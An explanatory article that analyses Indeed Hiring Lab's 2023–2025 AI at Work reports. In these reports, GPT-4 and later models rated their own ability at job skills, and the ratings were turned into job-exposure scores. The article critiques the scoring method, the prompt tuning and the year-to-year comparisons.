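# Indeed Hiring Lab's 2023 AI at Work Report on the exposure of jobs to generative AI

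## How GPT-4's ratings of its own abilities became scores for jobs

On September 21, 2023, Hiring Lab, the economic research arm of the job site Indeed, published *Indeed's AI at Work Report*, a study of how much generative AI could change jobs in the United States. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content, and the study dealt mostly with chatbots. The researchers, led by Hiring Lab economist Annina Hering, asked GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT, to rate how well it could perform 48 families of work skills. They then applied the ratings to more than 55 million job postings. The report put 19.8% of jobs at the highest of three levels of exposure to generative AI, 45.7% at the moderate level and 34.6% at the lowest. Hering concluded that many jobs would change but that the vast majority were unlikely to disappear.

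Hiring Lab studies the labor market using Indeed's job postings, résumés and records of job seekers' behavior, and it writes for employers, job seekers and policymakers. It states that its research is "never manipulated to obtain a desired result" and that it checks findings against outside data where it can. But Indeed, a subsidiary of Recruit Holdings (Indeed, *Global Labor Market and Workforce Trends*, 2026), had an interest in the subject, and its press release for the report also advertised its more than 100 AI-powered search and hiring features and a new tool that writes job descriptions. Nothing in the published method suggests that this interest biased the results, though a finding that AI will change most jobs and abolish few suits a company promoting AI products. Six weeks later, Indeed's chief executive, Hyams, repeated the headline figures to senators in *Statement to the U.S.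 Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023).

### Exposure, and the other estimates of 2023

Exposure means how much of a job's work AI could do or help with. It does not measure who uses AI or predict job loss. A highly exposed job might disappear, or the person who holds it might get more done, and the exposure score does not indicate which is more likely.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues had already tried to measure jobs' exposure to generative AI that year, in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They counted a task as exposed if a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), or software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs to do it at the same quality. Human annotators and GPT-4 both applied this definition to a US government database of occupations. About 19% of workers were in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed, when a task that needed extra software counted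 as half an exposed task. The share fell to 3%, by the human ratings, when the researchers left those tasks out, and rose to as much as 49% when they counted them in full.

The Pew Research Center also arrived at 19%, using a different method. For Kochhar (2023), *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?*, Pew's staff used their own judgment to sort 41 general work activities into high, medium and low exposure. They ranked occupations by the relative importance of the high-exposure activities and labeled the top quarter "most exposed", so a quarter of occupations would get that label regardless of what AI could do. The 19% is the share of workers who held those jobs in 2022.

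In *Generative AI and jobs*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization (ILO), Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond studied jobs worldwide and separated those that generative AI might automate from those it might augment. They predicted that augmentation would be more common than automation, and that high and upper-middle income countries would be affected most because more of their people do clerical work.

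Hiring Lab's figure of 19.8% is close to the one fifth that Eloundou and colleagues and Pew each found, but the agreement is mostly coincidence. Hiring Lab counted job postings, while the other two counted workers. It assessed skills rather than tasks or activities, and it called a job highly exposed only if GPT-4 rated itself well on at least 80% of the job's skills. With a threshold of 50%, which is closer to the one Eloundou and colleagues used, Hiring Lab's data would have put about 65% of postings in that group. Indeed's press release added the high and moderate levels together and led with this larger figure, rounded to 66%.

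### Postings, skills and families

The data were US postings on Indeed from August 1, 2022 to July 31, 2023 that mentioned at least one skill from a list Indeed had drawn up earlier. Using a full year evens out seasonal swings in hiring. (*Indeed's AI at Work Report*, a short research summary, gives the window as July 2022 to August 2023, but its chart gives the August-to-July dates.) Indeed Hiring Lab reported that the average posting mentioned only four skills. Software postings averaged 12, while postings for driving, cleaning or beauty work averaged two.

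"Skills" here covers anything from technical expertise to communication and leadership, but not licenses, certifications or degrees. Indeed Hiring Lab explained in a methodology post a few days after the report that it excluded these because a person can have a skill without the certificate, requirements differ between jurisdictions and employers, and only a human can hold a license. The exclusion is reasonable for a measure of what AI could do, but it means that two jobs with the same skills get the same score even if the law reserves one of them for licensed people. The score therefore leaves out a barrier that may matter a good deal in medicine or law.

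Indeed's taxonomy staff had sorted the more than 2,600 skills into 48 families. According to the methodology post, these range from five skills in the smallest family (aircraft) to 398 in the largest (healthcare and caregiving). But the main report places almost 40% of all the skills in the technology family, which would be about 1,000. Hiring Lab does not explain the discrepancy.

GPT-4 gave each family one rating, which was applied to every skill in the family. The broad entry "computer skills" and the programming language Java both count as "good" because GPT-4 rated technology as a whole "good". This is the crudest step in the method. It saved Hiring Lab from asking about thousands of skills one by one (it did so in 2024), but it hides all variation within a family and makes many skills' ratings depend on a single answer. If GPT-4 had rated technology "fair", at least several hundred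 skills would no longer have counted as "good".

### Twenty interviews and a four-point scale

GPT-4 rated its own ability in answer to a written prompt, without carrying out any of the skills. Hiring Lab took about 20 rounds of conversation, which the researchers called interviews, to word that prompt. In the first, they explored how to communicate with ChatGPT. Later they repeated and reworded questions and added context, until they had a prompt that asked for a table with a rating and an explanation for each skill family.

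The researchers first used a two-point scale, 0 for "cannot support" and 1 for "can support". It was too coarse, since they also wanted to know how well GPT-4 could perform a skill. They then considered scales of three and five points, but these had a neutral middle option. Survey respondents often pick the middle to avoid committing themselves, and after reading GPT-4's explanations for its middle ratings, the researchers concluded that the neutral option let GPT-4 avoid a definite rating too. They also couldn't say what a "neutral" impact on a skill would be. They removed the middle option and settled on four points: poor, fair, good and excellent.

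The final score loses much of that nuance because it groups "good" with "excellent" and "fair" with "poor". This makes the scale yes-or-no, with the dividing line where the neutral point used to be. A family that GPT-4 might have placed in the middle had to go on one side or the other, along with all its skills. For retail skills, GPT-4 rated itself "fair", explaining that it could help with retail strategy but could not do the person-to-person work. None of those skills then counted toward exposure, even though exposure is supposed to include assistance.

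A sentence in the final prompt reminding GPT-4 that the skills were ones a worker uses on the job had an outsized effect. In earlier rounds, without that reminder, GPT-4 had rated itself "good" at cooking, animal handling, and maintenance, installation and repair. Its explanations suggested to the researchers that these ratings reflected help for hobbyists and consumers, such as a recipe or instructions for fixing a tap, rather than professional work.

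On a charitable reading, they corrected a misunderstanding. The original question was ambiguous, the explanations showed where, and the new sentence resolved the ambiguity without mentioning cooking or suggesting a lower answer. It applied to all 48 families. The earlier ratings were also wrong for the purpose, because a chatbot cannot cook for a restaurant.

The less charitable reading is that the researchers kept asking GPT-4 until its answers matched what they already believed. Hiring Lab's account gives this some support, because the researchers write that they "didn't quite believe" the first ratings "and so we asked for more". They don't report questioning ratings they found plausible in the same way, such as the "good" for technology. If GPT-4 overrated its programming ability in 2023, this procedure was unlikely to catch it. Indeed Hiring Lab (2024) described the same habit more openly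 in its next study, where it adjusted the prompt whenever results "did not meet expectations".

Tuning a prompt is acceptable in itself, and Eloundou and colleagues did it too. They warned that GPT-4's labels were sensitive to the wording, order and level of detail of the instructions, and found that it gave the same label under two versions of the instructions only 76% of the time. But they tuned their prompt against labels assigned by people, published how often the model and the people agreed, and used the human ratings for their main results. Hiring Lab reports no human ratings to check GPT-4's against, and its 2023 documents don't mention running the final prompt more than once to see whether the ratings changed.

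Both readings seem partly right, because the added sentence made the ratings for manual work more accurate but also less independent of the researchers. That matters because the report uses GPT-4's ratings to support its argument that generative AI is bad at more skills than it is good at. It tells readers "don't just take our word for it", since GPT-4 had given the same assessment of itself. But for cooking, animals and repairs, GPT-4 gave that assessment only after the researchers had rejected its first answer.

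### From ratings to a score

A job's score is the percentage of its listed skills that GPT-4 rated itself "good" or "excellent" at. A score of at least 80% means high exposure, 50% to under 80% means moderate exposure, and under 50% means low exposure. Hiring Lab doesn't explain why it chose these cutoffs.

About a third of the skills belong to more than one family, and Hiring Lab divided their weight so as not to count them twice. Scrum, a method for managing software projects, sits in both the technology and the business operations families, so it counts 0.5 in each. A skill in three families counts 0.33 in each. Written out, the calculation is

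good-or-excellent share = 100 × (total weight in families rated "good" or "excellent") ÷ (total weight of all listed skills).

Suppose a hypothetical posting for an office coordinator lists four skills, one each from the communication, finance, technology and leadership families. GPT-4 rated itself "excellent" at communication and finance, "good" at technology and "fair" at leadership. Three of the four skills, or 75%, are therefore rated "good" or "excellent", which makes the posting moderately exposed. If the posting listed a business operations skill instead of the leadership skill, the share would rise to 100%, because GPT-4 rated itself "good" at business operations.

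A posting with four equally weighted skills can only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so all four must pass for it to reach the 80% needed for high exposure. The same is true of every skill in postings with one, two or three. A posting with five skills can still reach high exposure if one fails (80%), and a posting with 12 can if two fail (83%). Since the average posting mentions four skills, an employer can move a job from one exposure level to another by adding or dropping a single phrase, even if the job stays the same.

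Splitting a skill's weight between families can sometimes change whether a posting is highly exposed. It makes no difference for Scrum, because GPT-4 rated both of its families "good". But if Indeed's staff had also placed the coordinator's leadership skill in business operations, half of that skill's weight would count toward the share. The share would then be 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%, and the posting would be highly exposed.

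All this assumes that Hiring Lab scored each posting separately, which is unclear from the documents. The main report describes the 19.8% as a share of "all job postings analyzed", and the research summary refers to skills "listed in the job description". McGlauflin and Abrams (2023), in the *Fortune* newsletter *Researchers asked ChatGPT to rate which job skills it performs best*, took this to mean that Hiring Lab scored individual postings. Yet the methodology post says that the researchers calculated shares "by occupational group and occupations", which suggests that they pooled the skills of, say, all accountants and gave every accounting posting the same level. Scoring by occupation also fits better with the claim that virtually all jobs face some exposure, since a driving job posting that listed only two vehicle skills would score zero on its own. That autumn Indeed Hiring Lab (2023)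 matched the exposure levels to Census Bureau data on age, gender and race. It must have used levels for occupations in that analysis, because the Census data cover workers and their occupations, not job postings.

The two procedures can produce different shares of highly exposed jobs from the same ratings. In an occupation where every posting lists four skills, for example, half of the postings might score 100% and the other half 50%. Scoring each posting separately makes half of these jobs highly exposed, but pooling the postings gives the whole occupation a score of 75%, which is too low for any of its jobs to count as highly exposed.

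### The robustness checks

Hiring Lab compared its results with studies by Pew and the ILO, among others, and found them "broadly consistent", but it published no correlation or other measure of fit. Such agreement can show that the broad ordering, with office work above manual work, is not peculiar to Indeed's data. Because each study set its exposure cutoffs so differently, the agreement doesn't confirm the 19.8% figure. The studies also share a weakness, because none of them observed AI doing the work. Pew relied on its staff's judgment, and the ILO paper, like Hiring Lab, used GPT-4 as a rater, so a bias in the model could appear in both sets of results.

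The researchers also asked GPT-4 how important physical presence is to the skills. This could expose contradictions, for example a family that GPT-4 called both hands-on and within its abilities. But the same model supplied both answers, and a model that misjudges its abilities may do so consistently. (Hiring Lab's data on remote postings, which it compared with the scores separately, at least come from employers.)

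For the last check, Hiring Lab used data on candidates whom employers had rejected through Indeed to test whether incidental skills in the postings distorted the scores. The researchers identified a job's essential skills by how often employers asked for them, repeated the analysis with only those skills, and found no significant differences. They do not explain how they used the rejection data. Taken at face value, the result answers the concern that employers pad their postings with skills they hardly need. It does not show whether GPT-4's ratings were right, because both analyses used the same 48 ratings.

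## What the report found in September 2023

GPT-4 rated itself "excellent" at four of the 48 skill families: communication, language, math and finance. It rated itself "good" at 16 and "poor" or "fair" at the other 28. Based on these ratings, the report classed 19.8% of jobs as having high exposure, 45.7% moderate and 34.6% low. Indeed's press release combined the first two shares into "66%", which groups jobs where GPT-4 rated itself well on half of the skills with jobs where it did so on nearly all of them.

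### From driving to software development

Hering's chart ranks 47 occupation groups by their good-or-excellent share. Software development comes first, followed by IT operations and helpdesk, mathematics, information design and documentation, and legal work. Driving comes last. The next lowest are beauty and wellness, personal care and home health, nursing, and childcare. Physicians and surgeons are in the lower half, two places above retail.

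The text gives scores for three of the groups: 29% for driving, 57.6% for retail and a little over 95% for software development. In an October follow-up, Indeed Hiring Lab (2023) published figures for several more, which work out at 38.3% for personal care and home health, 39.1% for nursing, 39.4% for food preparation and 40.3% for construction. Hiring Lab had merged some groups by then, so the September scores may differ slightly. These four scores are so close that the order of the groups in the chart means little.

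Vehicle operation makes up 59% of the skills in a typical driving posting, and GPT-4 rated itself "poor" at it, which caps the driving score at 41%. GPT-4 rated itself well on the next four skill families (business operations, language, communication and technology), but together they account for only 23% of the skills. Smaller families add six points, bringing the score to 29%. The low score reflects a chatbot's inability to drive. Hering notes that other kinds of AI will be able to steer a vehicle, so drivers aren't necessarily safe from AI.

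Retail postings have a more even mix of skills. Business operations skills make up 25% of a typical posting, retail skills 15%, technology and leadership 10% each, and communication 8%. GPT-4 rated itself only "fair" at retail and leadership. Hering pays most attention to the retail rating and reproduces GPT-4's full explanation for it, but a "good" would have raised the score only to about 73%, which is still moderate exposure. The business operations rating matters more, because a "fair" there would have cut the score to about 33% and made exposure low.

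Technology skills make up 82% of a typical software development posting, and GPT-4 rated itself "good" at them. Business operations adds 7% and communication 2%. Engineering and leadership, at which GPT-4 rated itself "fair", account for 1% each.

### What the technology rating decided

If GPT-4 had rated itself "fair" at technology, software development would have lost those 82 points and scored about 13% instead of 95%. The same change would have lowered other scores too, though by much less:

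| | Published good-or-excellent share | Technology's share of skills | Score if technology were "fair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | just over 95% | 82% | about 13% |
| Retail | 57.6% | 10% | about 48% |
| Driving | 29% | 3% | about 26% |
| Average posting | 59% | 18.4% | about 41% |

Software development would have fallen from first place to below driving, and retail would have dropped from moderate to low exposure. Hering gives no breakdown for IT operations and helpdesk, but that category's exposure presumably depends on the same rating. Legal work and accounting, which probably need fewer technology skills, would have moved up.

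A "fair" rating for technology would have been plausible in 2023. GPT-4 rated itself "fair" at retail because it could help with one part of the work but not another. Hering describes software similarly: AI can produce a line of code but can't place it within the larger architecture a human developer has in mind. "Good" may still have been the better rating, but the choice was close, and this one rating of a very broad skill family determined which occupation group ranked first.

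### Is AI bad at more skills than it is good at?

Hering wrote that generative AI "is currently bad at more skills than it is good at". This is true of the skill families if "fair" counts as bad, since GPT-4 rated itself "poor" or "fair" at 28 of the 48. But counting families gives the five aircraft skills on Indeed's list as much weight as the technology skills, which number at least several hundred.

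Counting the skills that employers mention reverses the result. GPT-4 rated itself "poor" or "fair" at only 41% of the skills in the average posting, and "good" or "excellent" at the other 59%. This is because many of the skill families it rated itself highly on, such as communication and business operations, appear in many kinds of jobs. Business operations skills appear in 77% of retail postings, 71% of software postings and 28% of driving postings.

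Counting the 2,600 individual skills would probably also reverse the result, if the main report is right that almost 40% of them belong to technology. The other 19 families rated good or excellent would then need only a little over 10% of the skills to make a majority. The skills in postings are a better guide to how much of a typical job AI could help with, and they don't support Hering's sentence. They would support it if GPT-4 had rated technology "fair", because the average posting would then score about 41%.

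### Remote work and the most common jobs

Hering also compared the scores with Hiring Lab's data on the postings that advertised remote or hybrid work in July 2023. Groups with more remote work tended to have higher exposure, and driving, cleaning and beauty work were low on both. The report plots this relationship but doesn't give a correlation. Some overlap was almost inevitable, because GPT-4 gave low ratings to skills that need a person's hands or presence, and those skills also make a job hard to do remotely. The overlap complicates later comparisons with hiring, since a fall in postings for exposed jobs could reflect a decline in remote work instead of AI.

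The 25 most common jobs on Indeed accounted for 22% of postings, and 20 of them were less exposed than the average posting. Truck drivers had the lowest exposure score at 15%, about half that of the driving group. Caregivers, cooks, servers and registered nurses came next. Administrative assistants had the highest score, at about 90%. Judging by the order of the chart, the other four jobs above the average were customer service representatives, sales associates, technicians and sales representatives.

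Hering inferred from this that AI was unlikely to relieve the tight labor market of 2023 quickly. That was reasonable, since a chatbot can't fill a vacancy for a nurse or a cook. But a large number of postings doesn't prove a shortage, because jobs with high turnover also generate many postings. AI could also relieve shortages indirectly, if office workers who lost their jobs to it moved into other work. Retraining as a nurse takes years, though, so this is a weak objection to a claim about what would happen quickly.

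### Change or disappearance

Hering argued that most jobs would change but few would vanish, because each job requires many skills. Generative AI is good at some of those skills and bad at others, so it would take over parts of a job and leave the rest to a person.

The scores support the first half of this claim. In about 80% of jobs, GPT-4 rated itself "poor" or "fair" at more than a fifth of the skills, and even software development included a few such skills. The second half doesn't follow from the scores, because they give every listed skill the same weight, however much of the week it takes up, and don't measure how many people an employer needs for the work AI can't do.

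Svenja Gudell, Indeed's chief economist, agreed with Hering in the press release, saying that AI was more likely to "augment or streamline parts of a job" than to replace it. But her examples in interviews involved large cuts in staffing. In CBS News' *How the AI revolution is different*, she imagined an employer hiring five copy editors instead of 15. In the Washington Examiner's *AI job loss*, she described a company cutting its coders from ten to three, though she expected new jobs to replace those lost. Both examples are compatible with Hering's claim, because copy editing and coding still exist as occupations even though at least two thirds of the positions are gone. The phrase "unlikely to disappear" therefore doesn't mean that individual workers will keep their jobs.

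Cory Stahle, another Indeed economist, told the news site Quartz that people were unlikely to lose their jobs, then said that workers with AI skills would displace others. He also said Hiring Lab measured exposure because it was too early to know AI's overall impact. That is a sound reason to measure exposure, but it is also a reason to doubt predictions that few jobs will be lost.

Hering's claims about the limits of AI go furthest beyond the data. She calls empathy, intuition and manual dexterity "irreplaceable", writes that some human skills "simply can't be automated", and expects AI to remain "only decent (at best)" at most tasks. GPT-4's ratings are weak evidence about what one model could do in 2023, and they can't show what later models will be unable to do. They also don't fit all of her claims about the present. Her research summary lists advanced reasoning among AI's weaknesses,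 but GPT-4 rated itself "excellent" at math. The math in job postings may be mostly routine, however.

Her examples of a chef and a nurse fit the scores better. AI can refine a recipe but not chop an onion, and it can help with a diagnosis but not insert an IV, and food preparation and nursing both score about 39%. The example of the developer who still has to design the architecture fits a score of 95% less well, because the single rating for technology covers both architecture and routine coding.

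### Who held the exposed jobs

For the October follow-up, Indeed Hiring Lab matched its occupation groups to official job codes and applied the exposure levels to employed people in the Census Bureau's 2021 American Community Survey. About 1% of employment had no match. The main results were:

| Workers | In high-exposure jobs | In low-exposure jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Asian American and Pacific Islander | 21.5% | 24.3% |
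| Hispanic | 7.1% | 42% |
| Aged 16–24 | 5.6% | 38.4% |
| Aged 25–54 | 13.4% | 28.2% |
| Aged 55 and over | 11.5% | 29.1% |
| Men | 12.6% | 32% |
| Women | 11.2% | 27.1% |

Based on the figures for men and women, about 12% of all workers held highly exposed jobs, whereas 19.8% of postings were for such jobs. Hiring Lab doesn't comment on the gap. Employers may advertise exposed jobs more often than those jobs' share of employment would suggest, or the gap may arise because the follow-up gave one exposure level to everyone in a broad group, which averages out the extremes. Averaging would also explain why the share of workers in low-exposure jobs, about 30%, is below the 34.6% share of postings.

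The differences between demographic groups come entirely from the jobs people hold, since the method gives every worker in an occupation group the same score. Mathematics and computer occupations, which scored 94.9%, employed 11.9% of Asian American and Pacific Islander workers but only 2% of Hispanic workers. That difference accounts for about two thirds of the gap between them in high-exposure jobs, so the largest demographic finding also depends heavily on GPT-4's rating for technology. Hiring Lab suggests that Hispanic workers are less exposed partly because they work in a wider variety of jobs, but variety alone would bring a group closer to the average, not below it. A simpler explanation is that 42% of them work in low-exposure jobs.

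The age pattern has a similar cause. Food preparation and service employed 16.3% of workers aged 16 to 24 but 3.7% of those aged 25 to 54. Management, which scored 67.9%, employed 3% of the first group and 12.3% of the second. Exposure peaks in the middle age group, although SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, reported that older workers tended to have the highest exposure. The data compare people of different ages in one year, so they can't confirm Hiring Lab's suggestion that workers become more exposed as their careers advance.

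Hiring Lab describes women as slightly more exposed than men, which is true only if moderate exposure is included. By that measure, 72.8% of women and 68% of men are exposed. Men are slightly more likely than women to have high exposure.

### In the press and the Senate

The Hill's *Nearly 1 in 5 jobs 'highly exposed' to generative AI, report finds* stayed close to Hering's definitions. Other outlets treated exposure as a forecast of job loss. CBS News called software jobs the most exposed "to replacement by AI", and the Washington Examiner warned in its headline that coders faced the biggest risk of losing their jobs. The Examiner also listed retail among the low-exposure jobs, although retail's score of 57.6% makes its exposure moderate.

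McGlauflin and Abrams compared the ratings with hiring figures. Postings for software engineers had fallen 58% in the year to August 2023, compared with 40% for the tech industry as a whole, and postings for copywriters had fallen 53%, compared with 26% for marketing. They suggested that AI might already be having an effect, but acknowledged that the economy and a hiring correction could also explain the declines. Hyams, Indeed's chief executive, told them that whether AI could actually do a job mattered less than "whether employers think it can". If he was right, accurate exposure scores could still predict hiring poorly.

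On November 1, 2023, Hyams took the findings to a Senate forum on AI and the workforce, one of a series meant to help Congress draft legislation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*, the audience was mostly staff because senators were voting on a spending package. In his written statement, Hyams said that generative AI could perform more than half of the skills in nearly two thirds of jobs, and repeated the claim that it was bad at more skills than it was good at. He expected few jobs to be fully replaced but the labor market to "dramatically change". His policy recommendations covered human oversight, consistent standards and transparency for AI systems, particularly in hiring, which is Indeed's own business. They didn't draw on the exposure scores.

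In May 2025, Indeed CEO Chris Hyams told a conference that "today's generative AI" could do at least half of the skills reasonably well in about two thirds of jobs (Garfinkle, 2025, *Indeed CEO Chris Hyams says AI won't steal your job*). Garfinkle doesn't name the study behind this, but the share matches the 65.5% that Hiring Lab calculated in 2023 from the ratings of GPT-4, an older model.

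## How Hiring Lab changed the method in 2024 and 2025

Hiring Lab redesigned the study in 2024 and again in 2025. It still asked AI models to rate their own abilities and matched the ratings to job postings, but it changed the models, the questions, the rating scale and the way it turned ratings into scores.

### Rating skills one at a time

In 2023, each skill received the rating of its skill family. In *AI at Work*, Hering and Rojas (2024) had GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, rate more than 2,800 skills individually.

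Hiring Lab also replaced the single rating used in 2023, which gave GPT-4 no way to separate knowing about a skill from doing it. GPT-4o instead gave each skill three ratings from 1 to 5, covering its own theoretical knowledge of the skill, its own ability to solve problems with it, and how much the skill requires physical presence. It then used all three to rate how likely generative AI was to replace a person in performing the skill, from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

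For "nursing", which Indeed lists as a skill, GPT-4o rated its own knowledge "good" but its problem solving only "basic". It called physical presence "essential" and concluded that replacement was "unlikely". For Java, it rated its knowledge "good", its problem solving "moderate" and replacement "possible".

The ratings for problem solving and physical presence weren't fully separate. Indeed Hiring Lab found a strong correlation between them, and told GPT-4o to rate problem solving separately from the physical side of a skill where possible and to include the physical side otherwise. For skills where GPT-4o included it, a need for physical work therefore lowered two of the three ratings.

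GPT-4o rated no skill "very likely" to be replaced and 80 skills, or 2.8%, "likely". It rated 28.5% "possible" and the remaining 68.7% "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Hering and Rojas led with the first result and subtitled the report *Why GenAI is More Likely to Support Workers Than Replace Them*.

The new scale restored the middle option, which Hiring Lab had removed in 2023 because GPT-4 seemed to use it instead of giving a definite rating. For problem solving, GPT-4o gave 70.7% of skills the middle rating. These may be real assessments, since "moderate" has a clearer meaning than "neutral", but Hering and Rojas don't discuss the earlier concern. The middle option also affects their results by occupation. They report that GPT-4o could "possibly" or "likely" replace a person at more than 71% of the skills in software development postings and almost 78% of those in accounting postings. In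 accounting, 58% were only "possible" and 20% were "likely".

### Fifteen runs

Unlike in 2023, the researchers reported repeating the final prompt. They ran it 15 times and kept the most frequent rating for each skill, taking the lower one in a tie. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero. The ratings still varied:

| Rating | Skills with the same rating in all 15 runs |
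|---|---|
| Theoretical knowledge | 80.7% |
| Problem solving | 73.7% |
| Likelihood of replacement | 48.9% |
| Need for physical presence | 40.9% |

When the replacement ratings differed, they differed by no more than one point in 98.5% of cases. "Data entry" was the only skill GPT-4o rated "very likely" to be replaced, in one run out of 15. The physical ratings were less stable. Almost a quarter of the skills whose physical rating varied had a range of two points, and nine skills received both the lowest and the highest possible rating. This is surprising because whether a skill requires someone to be physically present seems the easiest of the four questions.

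Taking the most frequent answer handles occasional outliers like the one for data entry well, so the 2024 ratings are much less likely than the 2023 ones to depend on a lucky or unlucky run. But a model can misjudge its ability at a skill all 15 times, so Indeed Hiring Lab goes too far when it describes the consolidated result as proof that the method is robust.

A one-point difference also matters for the 2023 report, because one point separated "fair" from "good" and so decided whether a whole family of skills counted toward exposure. GPT-4 may have rated 48 broad families more consistently than GPT-4o rated thousands of skills, but Hiring Lab has published nothing that would settle this.

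### Two models and a grid

The 2023 and 2024 results each relied on one model's ratings of its own ability. For *AI at Work Report 2025*, Hering and Rojas (2025) tried several models and rejected some because their answers were poor, unstable or overconfident. They kept OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and had each rate 2,884 skills 15 times. They then pooled the 30 runs and again took the most frequent rating for each skill.

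They also stopped using replacement as the main measure. The new GenAI Skill Transformation Index sorts skills by how much generative AI could change the way people perform them, using only the ratings for problem solving and physical necessity. Hering and Rojas left out theoretical knowledge because the models now did well on it for nearly every skill. The two remaining ratings place each skill on a grid, and its position determines its category:

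| Problem solving | Physical presence essential | Highly necessary | Moderately necessary | Slightly necessary | Not necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | 0 | 1 (assisted) | 0 | 1 (hybrid) | 30 (full) |
| Good | 49 (assisted) | 232 (assisted) | 134 (hybrid) | 587 (hybrid) | 419 (hybrid) |
| Moderate | 550 (minimal) | 347 (minimal) | 33 (assisted) | 188 (assisted) | 42 (assisted) |
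| Basic | 203 (minimal) | 25 (minimal) | 2 (minimal) | 29 (minimal) | 12 (minimal) |

The numbers are counts of skills. A fifth row, for "minimal" problem solving, is empty.

Under minimal transformation, people still perform the skill much as before, as with patient care. Under assisted transformation, AI offers limited help, such as templates or basic research, but a person still applies the skill, as in teaching. Under hybrid transformation, AI does most of the routine work while a person oversees it and handles exceptions, as in proofreading. Under full transformation, AI could perform well-structured tasks on its own.

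Basic math is one of the 30 skills in the top right corner, the only position that counts as full transformation. For basic math, the models rated their own problem solving "exceptional" and physical presence "not necessary". A problem-solving rating of "good" would have made it a hybrid skill, and a rating of "moderate" would have made it an assisted one.

Overall, 40% of skills fell under minimal transformation, 19% under assisted, 40% under hybrid and 1% under full. All but one of the 1,141 hybrid skills have a "good" rating for problem solving. If the models had rated themselves "moderate" on those skills instead, nearly the whole hybrid category would have become assisted.

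"Minimal" is also a misleading name for some of the skills it covers. The models rated their own problem solving "moderate" for 897 of them, almost a third of all the skills on the list. These skills are in the category only because they need a person to be present, and AI might still give a nurse real help with some of them.

### How far the two models differed

The models still rated the likelihood of replacement, although the index doesn't use it. The methodology chart shows the results for each model. Reading its bars in the order of the legend gives these shares of skills:

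| Likelihood of replacement | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 26% | 17% | 22% |
| Possible | 22% | 39% | 26% |
| Unlikely | 30% | 37% | 31% |
| Very unlikely | 21% | 6% | 20% |

Claude used both ends of the scale more often than GPT-4.1, which chose "possible" and "unlikely" more often. The totals differ so much that the two models must have rated at least 24% of the skills differently. The actual share may be much higher, because differences in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Hering and Rojas don't publish how often the models gave the same rating to individual skills.

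Pooling settles these disagreements without showing which model was right. If Claude rates a skill "likely" in all 15 of its runs and GPT-4.1 splits its runs between "possible" and "unlikely", pooling uses Claude's rating because it is more consistent. If both models are perfectly consistent but disagree, the result is a tie and pooling uses the lower rating. The pooled figures are much closer to Claude's than to GPT-4.1's.

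Using two companies' models is still an improvement, because it reveals some of the uncertainty that using a single model hides. But it doesn't provide an outside check. Both models rated what AI can do without performing the skills, and the researchers chose them partly by judging the quality of their answers.

### Jobs in the 2025 report

Hering and Rojas applied the categories to more than 53.5 million US postings from May 2024 to April 2025. In the average posting, 46% of skills were in the hybrid or full categories, 12% in assisted and 42% in minimal. They then grouped occupations by the share of their skills in the hybrid and full categories combined. Occupations with the most potential for transformation made up 26% of postings, those with moderate potential 54%, and those with the least 20%.

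Software development came first, as in 2023, with 81% of its skills in the hybrid category. This is reassuring about the 2023 result, which depended on GPT-4's one rating for all of technology: two other models, rating the skills separately, reached a similar conclusion. (The 2024 report covered only 16 occupations, and there software came third, after accounting and marketing.)

The bottom of the ranking changed more. In 2023 driving ranked last, scoring about ten points below nursing and construction because of GPT-4's "poor" rating for vehicle operation. In the new ranking, construction, nursing and childcare were all below driving, and childcare was last. In nursing postings, 68% of skills fell under minimal transformation. Hering and Rojas don't explain the reversal, and Hiring Lab also changed its occupation groups, which now numbered 52.

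Some occupations in between moved a long way. Legal work fell from fifth to 19th. Retail had ranked just below physicians and surgeons in 2023 but was now 20 places above them. GPT-4's "fair" rating for retail skills no longer lowered retail's rank, and the physical demands of medicine counted for more.

The authors also wrote more bluntly about jobs than Hering had in 2023. They expected developers to move from writing code to directing AI. They said the productivity gain "virtually guarantees that fewer people will be needed" for the same output, though employers might need more developers if output grew. The index doesn't measure productivity or demand for software, so it can't show which effect will be larger.

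### Why 19.8% and 26% do not make a trend

It is tempting to conclude that the share of highly exposed jobs rose from 19.8% in 2023 to 26% in 2025. Hering and Rojas don't make this comparison, and the two figures measure different things:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | GPT-4 | GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| What the models rated | 48 skill families | 2,884 individual skills |
| Scale | One four-point rating | Two five-point ratings, combined in a grid |
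| Skills that count | "Good" or "excellent" | Hybrid or full transformation |
| Average share of such skills in a posting | 59% | 46% |
| Share of jobs in the top group | 19.8% | 26% |

The average share fell by 13 points while the top group grew, because the 2025 method is stricter about skills and more lenient about jobs. A skill now counts only if the models do well at problem solving and the skill doesn't depend heavily on physical presence. But a job can now reach the top group with less than 80% of its skills counting. Only software development and data and analytics had hybrid shares close to 80%, and those two groups could hardly make up a quarter of all postings. With the 2023 cutoff, the 2025 figure would probably have been well below 26%, and the apparent trend would have been downward.

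### Did the models get better?

The ratings from 2024 and 2025 are easier to compare, because both years used individual skills and five-point scales. Hering and Rojas found that the ratings had generally risen. To check that changes in the skill list hadn't caused the rise, they reviewed the definitions of all 2,884 skills. Eleven had minor updates, and only HTML had both a new definition and a significantly different rating. They concluded that the rise reflected "genuine gains" in what AI could do.

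Hiring Lab's main example is that 19 skills, or 0.7%, were now "very likely" to be replaced, up from none. The charts show larger changes, including a rise from 2.8% to 22% in the share of skills rated "likely". GPT-4o had rated its problem solving "good" for only 101 skills, all of which needed little or no physical presence. On the 2025 grid, those 101 skills, less than 4% of the list, would have been hybrid, and none would have been in the full category. A year later, the two categories together held 41% of skills.

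Models improved between GPT-4o and the 2025 pair, so some of this rise is probably real. But the definitions check rules out only one other explanation. A newer model might also use the word "good" more freely or respond differently to the prompt. Claude and GPT-4.1 both date from 2025 but gave quite different ratings, so switching models can change the ratings even when AI as a whole has not advanced.

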